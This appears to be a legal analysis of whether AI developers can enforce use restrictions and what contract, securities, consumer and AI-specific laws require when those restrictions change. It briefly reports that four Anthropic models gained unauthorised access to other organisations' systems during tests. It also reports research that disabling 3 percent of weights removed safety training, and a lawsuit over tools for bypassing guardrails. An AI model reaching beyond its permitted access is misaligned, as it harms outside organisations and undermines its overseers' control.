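A developer does not need a copyright to sue for breach of contract, but it has to show that the user agreed to the terms. Courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button, and generally refuse to enforce terms that merely appear on a website. Large developers can easily show agreement by customers who sign up with them.

The federal Copyright Act poses a harder problem because it overrides, or preempts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect. Otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict material that Congress left free for everyone to use.

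Federal courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit appeals court in Chicago held that a simple contract is not equivalent to copyright, because it binds only the two parties. The Second Circuit, in New York, took a stricter view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law overrode Genius's terms because Genius was using them to control copying, which copyright law already governs.

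Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from X, Elon Musk's social network. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, held that X could not use standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users to create "its own private copyright system".

Henderson and Lemley think restrictions on harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable than bans on competition. A rule against training a competing model on a developer's outputs is very close to a rule against copying, while a rule against impersonating people concerns what the user does with the output and protects interests that copyright does not. Narrow, specific restrictions of this kind might survive, so a ban on weapons work may be easier to defend in court than a ban on building a competing service.

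Even a developer that sued for breach and won might recover very little. Suppose a customer pays $2 million for access to a model and uses it to design weapons in breach of the policy. The developer has received its fee, the people harmed are not parties to the contract, and damage to the developer's reputation is hard to value.

Developers also have a strategic reason not to sue users. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms now forbid such training. A ruling that such terms are enforceable would help the website owners sue the developers.

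### The first lawsuits

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people over misuse of the OpenAI models it hosts. According to CyberScoop's report on the lawsuit, the company alleged that they had used stolen credentials and custom software to break into the service and generate harmful content. They resold access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025).

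SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft sues cybercriminal operation that developed tools to bypass AI safety guardrails* (2025) noted that the complaint cited Microsoft's use policy. The complaint also relied on federal laws against hacking and racketeering. The hacking law fits a case about stolen credentials, but it would not help against a customer who logs in lawfully and then breaks the use policy. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that misusing legitimate access does not violate that law.

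xAI's suit is a more direct test. On 14 July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, in federal court in Texas for allegedly using Grok to create child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) called the case one of the first by an AI company against a user over explicit material. Police had arrested Harwood in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts over ten weeks and asked Grok to sexualise them, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

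Child sexual abuse material is already illegal, so this case cannot show how a court would treat a ban on something lawful, such as ordinary weapons work. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* points out that xAI is itself a defendant in several courts over whether a developer is responsible for what its users make. xAI therefore also had a defensive reason to sue, because a suit against a user fits its argument that users are responsible.

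A dispute over legal data is an example of enforcement under a new owner. In 2021 Fastcase, a legal publisher, licensed its database of court decisions to Alexi, a legal AI company. Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database* (2025) reports Fastcase's claim that the licence allowed only internal research by Alexi's staff lawyers. Clio, a legal software company, has since become Fastcase's owner.

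Fastcase sued on 26 November 2025, alleging that Alexi had used the data to train and run a competing product. It also alleges that Alexi never tried to renegotiate the licence, according to the law firm Proskauer (2025). Fastcase wants the court to order the resulting model weights destroyed, but Alexi denies any breach (LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*). The old restriction protects the new owner's business in this case. A buyer would have much less reason to sue over one that protects only outsiders.

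### Licence conditions and promises

A copyright licence permits someone to do what would otherwise infringe the copyright. A condition limits that permission, so a user who copies the work in breach of a condition infringes the copyright. A covenant is a promise separate from the permission, so a user who breaks one breaches a contract but still has a licence, at least until the owner ends it.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) shows why it matters whether a licence term is a condition or a promise. Robert Jacobsen released software for controlling model trains free of charge, provided that anyone who distributed it credited the authors and identified any changes. He alleged that a competitor had copied parts of it without doing so. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that these terms were conditions, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement. If they had been promises, he might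 have recovered almost nothing, because he had given the software away.

*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) limits what a copyright owner can turn into a condition. Blizzard forbade players of its online game World of Warcraft to use bots, which are programs that play the game automatically, and MDY sold one. The Ninth Circuit held that the ban on bots was only a promise, because a condition must concern one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The court declined to rely on the copy a computer makes in memory whenever it runs a program, since that would have let any software company turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement.

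A ban on weapons work looks much more like Blizzard's rule than Jacobsen's. A defence contractor that runs a downloaded model to choose targets copies it just as a hospital does when running it to read scans. Even if copyright protected the weights and the licence called the ban a condition, a court following *MDY* would probably treat it as a promise. A rule requiring anyone who distributes the model to pass on its restrictions is closer to Jacobsen's terms, because distribution is one of the owner's exclusive rights.

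### Passing restrictions on to later users

Developers of open-weight models try to bind later users through licence conditions on redistribution. Meta's Llama licences require anyone who passes on the model to include a copy of the licence. OpenRAIL, a family of licences used for the image generator Stable Diffusion, also requires distributors to write the use restrictions into their own agreements with the next user, as terms the distributor can enforce.

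Rules requiring users to pass on a licence's restrictions are necessary because a contract binds only the people who made it, a principle called privity. Suppose a start-up downloads a model under an OpenRAIL licence and posts an altered copy without the restrictions, and a drone manufacturer downloads that copy. The developer could sue the start-up for failing to pass on the restrictions, but it has no contract with the manufacturer. A valid copyright would close this gap, because the manufacturer would then need the developer's permission to copy the model.

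Copies without restrictions are common. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. They also found that Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, ran a web page for using the model that showed no terms. When unofficial copies of Llama appeared online in 2023, Meta sent copyright notices to have them removed, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

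Built-in safeguards do little to enforce use limits once people have the weights. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3 percent of a model's weights disabled its safety training.

The licences may still influence large companies, which would often rather follow doubtful terms than pay for a lawsuit they would probably win. Meta's 2024 exception for defence contractors suggests that such companies want permission. A small group that intends to do harm is not concerned about legal costs or permission.

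### What a new owner inherits

A buyer that takes over a developer's contracts can sue over earlier breaches as well as new ones. Harwood's alleged breaches began before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI sued five months after the purchase.

The buyer can also waive the restrictions. It could give a defence contractor a separate licence, announce that it will not object to military use, or do nothing. Under California law, which governs Meta's Llama licences, the right to sue over a written contract usually expires after four years. A buyer that ignores a breach for that long loses the claim without announcing a change of policy.

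A company that buys a developer has less power to withdraw a model that is already public. OpenRAIL licences describe their copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable, so users who follow the terms can keep using the model whoever owns the developer. The licences can also outlast the developer. If it closed and nobody bought its rights, the restrictions would still be in every copy of the licence, but probably nobody could enforce them on the developer's behalf.

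A statute can require a developer's owner to enforce a use limit. California's AI Transparency Act requires some developers to make their licensees preserve hidden labels that identify AI-generated content. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the labelling must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A new owner could not waive this rule. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone will enforce the licence terms the Act requires, but the duty to stop using the system comes from the Act itself, so it may not depend on the weak copyright claim.

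### Why outsiders cannot compel enforcement

US courts sometimes let an outsider who would benefit from a contract enforce it as a third-party beneficiary, but the benefit alone is not enough. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court also required that helping the outsider be a motivating purpose of the contract, and that a suit by the outsider fit what the parties reasonably expected.

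Someone living in a war zone could argue that a weapons ban exists to protect people like her. The developer would probably reply that it wrote the ban to protect its reputation and limit its liability, and that neither it nor its customers expected strangers to sue. Many contracts expressly rule out such claims. Google, for example, states in its general terms that they create no legal rights for other people, even those who benefit from them.

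Even if a court let someone outside the contract enforce it, that person could enforce only what the contract promises. They might be able to sue a customer who broke a promise not to build weapons, but they could not make the developer close the customer's account, because the developer did not promise to enforce the ban. Other customers are in the same position, because each has a separate contract with the developer.

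In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualised images of her that Grok had produced without her consent. xAI countersued, arguing that she had breached a clause in her user agreement that required her to sue in Texas, according to Newsday. She replied that the terms did not apply because her claim had nothing to do with her own use of the service (Fortune, 2026). Whichever side is right, xAI could at least try to use its terms against her, but those terms gave her no comparable right to make xAI enforce its ban on such images.

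Public authorities do not need a contract to sue people who misuse AI models. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney invoked California's law against unfair business practices to sue the operators of websites that used altered open-weight models to create intimate images without consent. Henderson and Lemley think legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid, because a developer enforces its terms only when doing so serves its interests.

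### A contract that an outsider could enforce

A developer that wanted its ban on fully autonomous weapons to survive a change of ownership could sign a contract giving an outside organisation the right to enforce the ban.

| Term | What the contract would provide |
|---|---|
| Restriction | The developer will not supply its models for weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, and will cut off any customer it finds using them that way |
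| Beneficiary | A named nonprofit signs the contract and can sue in its own name |
| Information | An independent auditor reviews the developer's military contracts every year and reports any breach to the nonprofit |
| Remedy | The nonprofit can seek a court order to stop the supply, a fixed payment for each breach and its legal costs |
| Amendment | The developer cannot change or waive the restriction without the nonprofit's written consent |
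| Sale | The developer cannot transfer its models unless the buyer signs the same contract |

The nonprofit should sign the contract itself so that it does not have to prove the parties intended to benefit it. Signing would also avoid the problem at Ben & Jerry's, where the promise was made mainly to a company that the buyer came to own. The bar on amendment would matter even more if the nonprofit were only a third-party beneficiary, because under the usual US rule the parties to a contract can change a beneficiary's rights until the beneficiary has accepted them, relied on them or sued.

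The remedy is the hardest part to draft. Courts refuse to enforce a fixed payment that works as a penalty, and the nonprofit would struggle to show that a weapons sale had cost it millions of dollars. The nonprofit would therefore depend mainly on a court order. But a judge might hesitate, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case, to interrupt military supplies during a war. A bankrupt developer could probably also reject the contract.

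No AI developer discussed here is known to have signed such a contract. OpenAI's memorandum with California is the closest, since the attorney general can go to court over it, but it lists no forbidden uses.

Developers have good commercial reasons to avoid these contracts. The developer would give up the freedom to change its mind. Military customers would object to an auditor reading their contracts, and some could not legally allow it. Buyers might offer less for a company bound by a permanent restriction that another organisation was ready to sue to enforce. The developer would get little in return unless its investors, staff or other customers demanded the promise.

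A narrower contract might be easier to accept. It could cover one restriction for five years, use an auditor with a security clearance and send disputes to private arbitration. If a developer signed it shortly before a sale, it would bind the first new owner during the years when that owner might be most tempted to drop the restriction.

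## What disclosure law requires when a restriction changes

As far as is publicly known, no AI developer has given an outsider the right to stop it from dropping a weapons ban. But securities law limits what a developer may tell investors about such a ban, consumer law limits what it may tell users, and newer laws in California and the European Union require it to publish or record some of its rules. These laws mostly leave a developer free to change a use restriction, but they may penalise it for claiming to keep one it has waived.

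### What a listing adds

A company that sells shares to the US public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement includes the prospectus and describes the company's business, finances and main risks. Once listed, the company must file annual and interim reports. It must also report certain events within four business days, such as a change of control or a director's resignation. Changing a use policy is not one of these events, so a listed developer could delete its weapons clause without an immediate filing. It would have to address the deletion in its next periodic report only if the change mattered to the business or made something else in the report misleading.

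Investors can sue over false statements in two main ways. One is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable if its registration statement, on the day it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted one that the rules required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful.

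Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. If the shares were trading at $70 when investors sued, the most they could recover under Section 11 would be $13 a share, or about $12.7 billion for the whole offering, minus any part of the drop that Anthropic proved was not caused by inaccuracies in the prospectus. But Section 11 would not help them if Anthropic dropped a restriction in 2027, because the prospectus only had to be accurate when it took effect in November 2026.

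Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud, covers later statements too, including blog posts and interviews. Investors must prove that the company misled them about a material fact, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that this caused their loss. The rule applies to private companies, but investors can use it much more easily against listed ones. Courts presume that people who buy widely traded shares rely on the company's public statements, because the market price reflects those statements. Thousands of investors can therefore sue together without each proving that they read the statement.

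### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the discussion of risks in Anthropic's October filing was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's listing documents. Part of it covered the consequences of refusing the Department of War. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic thought the dispute might cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

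Anthropic also warned that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. But it did not promise to change course and expected to keep speaking out on AI policy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

Anthropic told buyers on the first page of its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it has a duty to balance profit against its public purpose and may put that purpose first. An investor who later objected when the company refused a contract could hardly claim that it had hidden this.

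Anthropic was less definite about safety. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company described its model release decisions as case by case and said its assessments might lead it to delay, restrict or withhold a model. It did not commit to any of these steps. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety to sound more like a normal business.

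The listing also made public the agreement governing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Sharma found that outside shareholders can enforce the agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At the listing price, that stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars, so very few investors could ever enforce the agreement.

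SpaceX, by contrast, warned about Grok's lack of restrictions. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, its prospectus disclosed that agencies around the world were investigating matters including harmful content, and that SpaceX could lose access to some markets because of the investigations into sexually abusive images. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quoted a passage on Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode, which SpaceX said it had designed to produce "less reserved or irreverent outputs". SpaceX could restrict these modes, and Anthropic could loosen its restrictions, without contradicting either company's warnings.

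SpaceX told British investors to buy shares only on the basis of the prospectus and a separate disclosure summary. An investor who bought because of a promise on xAI's website would therefore find it harder to show that relying on that promise was reasonable.

### How a risk warning works

A specific warning protects the company. If Anthropic tells investors that its refusal could drive customers away, and those customers then leave, the investors would struggle to show that it deceived them. Courts generally protect predictions that come with meaningful warnings like this. A 1995 law gives similar protection to predictions in the reports that companies file after listing, but it does not cover initial public offerings.

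The warning also makes the restriction more visible. To explain the risk of losing government business, Anthropic would have to tell investors which uses it had refused. If it later allowed those uses, it would have to revise the explanation, and a reader comparing two annual reports could notice the change. This applies only to restrictions that matter enough to the business to appear in the filings, and a limit on campaign messages might never appear there.

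A warning can mislead if the company describes something as a possibility after it has happened. In its 2016 annual report, Facebook warned that people might improperly obtain or misuse its users' data. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. Shareholders sued after the scandal became widely known in 2018 and the share price fell. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed claims over these warnings to proceed. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case in November 2024 but dismissed the appeal without deciding it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore still binds federal courts in California.

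A company can make the same mistake by repeating an old warning. In 2018 Alphabet discovered a software flaw that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over those reports to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled it for $350 million.

Anthropic's lawyers seem to have learned from these cases. The company told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, as Mills reported. A developer that has already granted an exception to a use restriction needs to be equally careful, because warning that it "may"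 grant exceptions would suggest it had not yet done so.

### Checkable facts and vague praise

A company's statements about ethics and compliance can be too general for investors to sue over. In 2016 regulators barred the health insurer Cigna from enrolling new customers in certain Medicare plans because of serious compliance failures, and its shares fell. Shareholders sued, citing a pamphlet on Cigna's code of ethics and statements in its annual reports that it had policies for complying with the law. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. It called the ethics statements a "textbook example" of puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it, and found the compliance statements too generic as well.

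The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in a 2017 case about Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaking its code of conduct. The court held that such codes are aspirational, so publishing one does not guarantee that everybody follows it.

A developer therefore takes little legal risk by telling investors it is "committed to responsible AI", but much more by making a statement that outsiders can check. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it supported all lawful national security uses of AI apart from two exceptions, and that, to the best of its knowledge, these had not affected "a single government mission to date". If Anthropic had been secretly allowing one of the two excluded uses at the time, investors could have cited a specific false statement.

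A posted use policy is harder to classify. The sentence "users may not develop weapons" is a rule for customers, so a developer could argue that, despite its definite wording, it does not describe how the company enforces that rule. Anthropic states publicly that it regularly updates its policy, so an investor could not claim to have expected the wording to stay the same. The policy also allows tailored terms for some government customers, which makes it hard for an investor to claim to have expected no exceptions.

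In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that opinions can also mislead if they leave out facts about what the speaker knew or had checked. A developer that wrote "we believe our customers follow our use policy" could be liable if its staff had repeatedly reported the opposite.

### When a company can stay silent

A company can most easily avoid making a false statement about a subject by not mentioning it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), Macquarie owned a subsidiary that stored heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. An international rule was about to restrict the use of that oil in shipping, but Macquarie had not discussed the rule's effect on its business. When customers gave up storage space in 2018, Macquarie's share price fell by about 41 percent. Investors argued that SEC rules had required the company to disclose the threat.

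The Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission cannot support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another rule required the disclosure. Investors must show a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The Court's example was a child who has eaten a whole cake and tells his parents only that he had dessert.

Section 11 is stricter because it makes a company liable for omitting facts that the rules required in its registration statement. A developer therefore has more reason to disclose a secret exception when it first sells shares than afterwards. The SEC can also act against a company that leaves required information out of its reports.

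Investors may object to an omission long before they can prove a legal claim. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reported that SOC Investment Group had criticised SpaceX for not mentioning Elon Musk's statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". That criticism concerned the value of the business, but an investor could write a similar letter asking whether a developer had waived any of its use restrictions.

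### A secret exception, from contract to lawsuit

Suppose a listed developer writes in its March annual report, "We do not permit the use of our models for mass surveillance." In June it signs a secret contract that lets one government agency use them for mass surveillance. The posted policy stays the same, and the developer repeats the sentence in its August report. A newspaper reveals the contract in November, and the shares fall from $100 to $88 in a day.

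The March sentence was true when the developer wrote it. Courts disagree about whether a company must update a true statement that later becomes false, and those that recognise such a duty keep it narrow, so an investor who bought in April would probably have no claim. The August sentence was false, and the executives who approved the contract knew it.

The developer would argue that the exception was not material, especially if the contract brought in only 1 percent of revenue. Its own risk warnings could defeat that argument. If it had told investors that its restrictions affected its reputation, its staff and its relations with governments, it could hardly argue that a reasonable investor would not care whether it kept them.

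Suppose a pension fund bought 10,000 shares at $100 in September. If competitors' shares also fell 4 percent on the day of the newspaper report, about $4 of the $12 fall probably had nothing to do with the contract. The fund could seek the other $8 a share, or $80,000 in total.

The fund's prospects depend heavily on how the developer worded the August report.

| Wording in the August report | Strength of a Rule 10b-5 claim |
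|---|---|
| "We do not permit mass surveillance" | Strong, because the sentence was false and specific |
| "We may in future allow exceptions to our ban on mass surveillance" | Fairly strong in California, because the developer had already allowed one |
| "Our policy forbids mass surveillance unless we agree otherwise with a customer" | Weak, because the sentence was accurate |
| "We are committed to responsible AI" | Very weak, because the sentence is too vague |
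| No mention of surveillance | None, unless the omission made another statement misleading |

A well-advised developer would use the third version. It could then grant as many exceptions as it liked, and investors would know only that exceptions were possible.

The fund's claim also depends on the fall in the share price. If investors had welcomed the surveillance contract and the shares had risen to $110, the fund would have lost nothing and could not recover damages for the same false sentence. This makes securities law a poor safeguard for restrictions that cost the company money. Even if the fund won, the developer would pay investors, correct its next report and keep the surveillance contract, and the people under surveillance would receive nothing.

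### What a developer owes its users

US consumer law also focuses on honesty. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer advertised a chatbot as one that no government could use for surveillance, then secretly made an exception, users who had chosen it for that reason could complain of deception. Consumers can't sue under the Act, so the FTC would have to take up the case, but state consumer laws often let consumers sue directly.

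The FTC has been strictest about changes that apply retroactively. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, had promised not to share customers' personal information. In 2003 it began renting out that information and later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. In a 2004 settlement, Gateway agreed to get customers' consent before again applying a new policy to information it had already collected, and it gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

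In February 2024 FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI, warning companies that quietly changing their terms to allow more uses of existing data, including AI training, could be unfair or deceptive. The warning is nonbinding guidance. The agency has since become more reluctant to police AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's policy on AI.

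These cases fit a promise about personal data much better than a ban on weapons work. Gateway's customers had given it their information in reliance on its promise, and it still held that information when it changed the policy. If a developer openly permits weapons work from next month, the change doesn't affect anything its users have already given it, unless it also promised to keep their data or conversations away from military projects. It would then probably need their consent to use the old data that way, but it could still change the rule for everybody else.

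### California's law on safety frameworks

California's SB 53 applies more directly to AI developers. Its strictest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

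A developer therefore cannot lawfully ignore its framework, but it can rewrite the framework, and the law does not let anybody reject the reasons it publishes for the change. If the framework is loosely worded, the developer can also argue that it has complied. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the requirement did not apply to that model and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

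Most use restrictions fall outside these frameworks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through events such as a biological attack. The definition excludes the federal government's lawful activities, so a developer could accept the Department of War's demand to allow all lawful uses without having to treat those uses as a catastrophic risk.

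Developers can also keep their voluntary promises separate from the framework that SB 53 requires them to follow. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says that the company uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Breaking the voluntary policy would not by itself violate the duty to follow the framework. But SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them.

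Under another part of SB 53, a developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the model's use. If the developer deleted its weapons clause between releases, this rule would not require it to report the deletion until the next release. The rule also covers only general restrictions, so the developer could leave out an exception for a single customer, such as the terms Anthropic agreed with the department.

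The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.5 percent of the value of Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the department.

### What the EU requires developers to document

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation that includes the model's acceptable-use policies, and to keep it up to date. Developers must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build the model into their own products a separate set of information that covers the policies. They do not have to publish either one. Models released under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they pose systemic risks.

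If a developer dropped its weapons clause, it would have to update these documents, and the companies building on its model would learn of the change. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed a voluntary code of practice under which developers keep old versions of the documentation for ten years. A regulator could therefore compare the policy before and after a sale, but it could not order the new owner to restore the clause just because the old owner had included it.

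EU officials may find it harder to see an exception for the military, because the Act does not apply to AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer could argue that the documentation duty did not cover its terms for such a system, although its general policy for the underlying model would still have to be accurate.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who can enforce it | What happens if a developer drops a restriction |
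|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | In force | Investors who lost money, and the SEC | The developer may drop it, but may not mislead investors about it |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | In force | The FTC | The developer may drop it, but may need consent to use data collected under an earlier promise |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | California's attorney general | The developer may drop it, but must publish its reasons within 30 days if this materially changes its safety framework |
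| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines available since August 2026 | The European Commission | The developer may drop it, but must update its documentation |

### Disclosure to customers and the public

Customers can negotiate for more notice than these laws require. Sharma recommends that companies buying AI ask for notice when a promised protection materially changes, and for the right to have the problem fixed or end the contract. A hospital group with such a clause would learn of a new military exception even if the developer had not changed its public policy. The clause would make the exception harder to keep secret, and the developer would have to weigh the military contract against the customers it might lose.

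People who are neither investors nor customers have no such bargaining power. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus, covering the risks to everyone else. Legislators who took up the idea could require developers to list every use restriction they had waived in the past year and the type of customer that benefited. Governments would probably insist on keeping some military exceptions secret, but a developer could still disclose how many it had granted.
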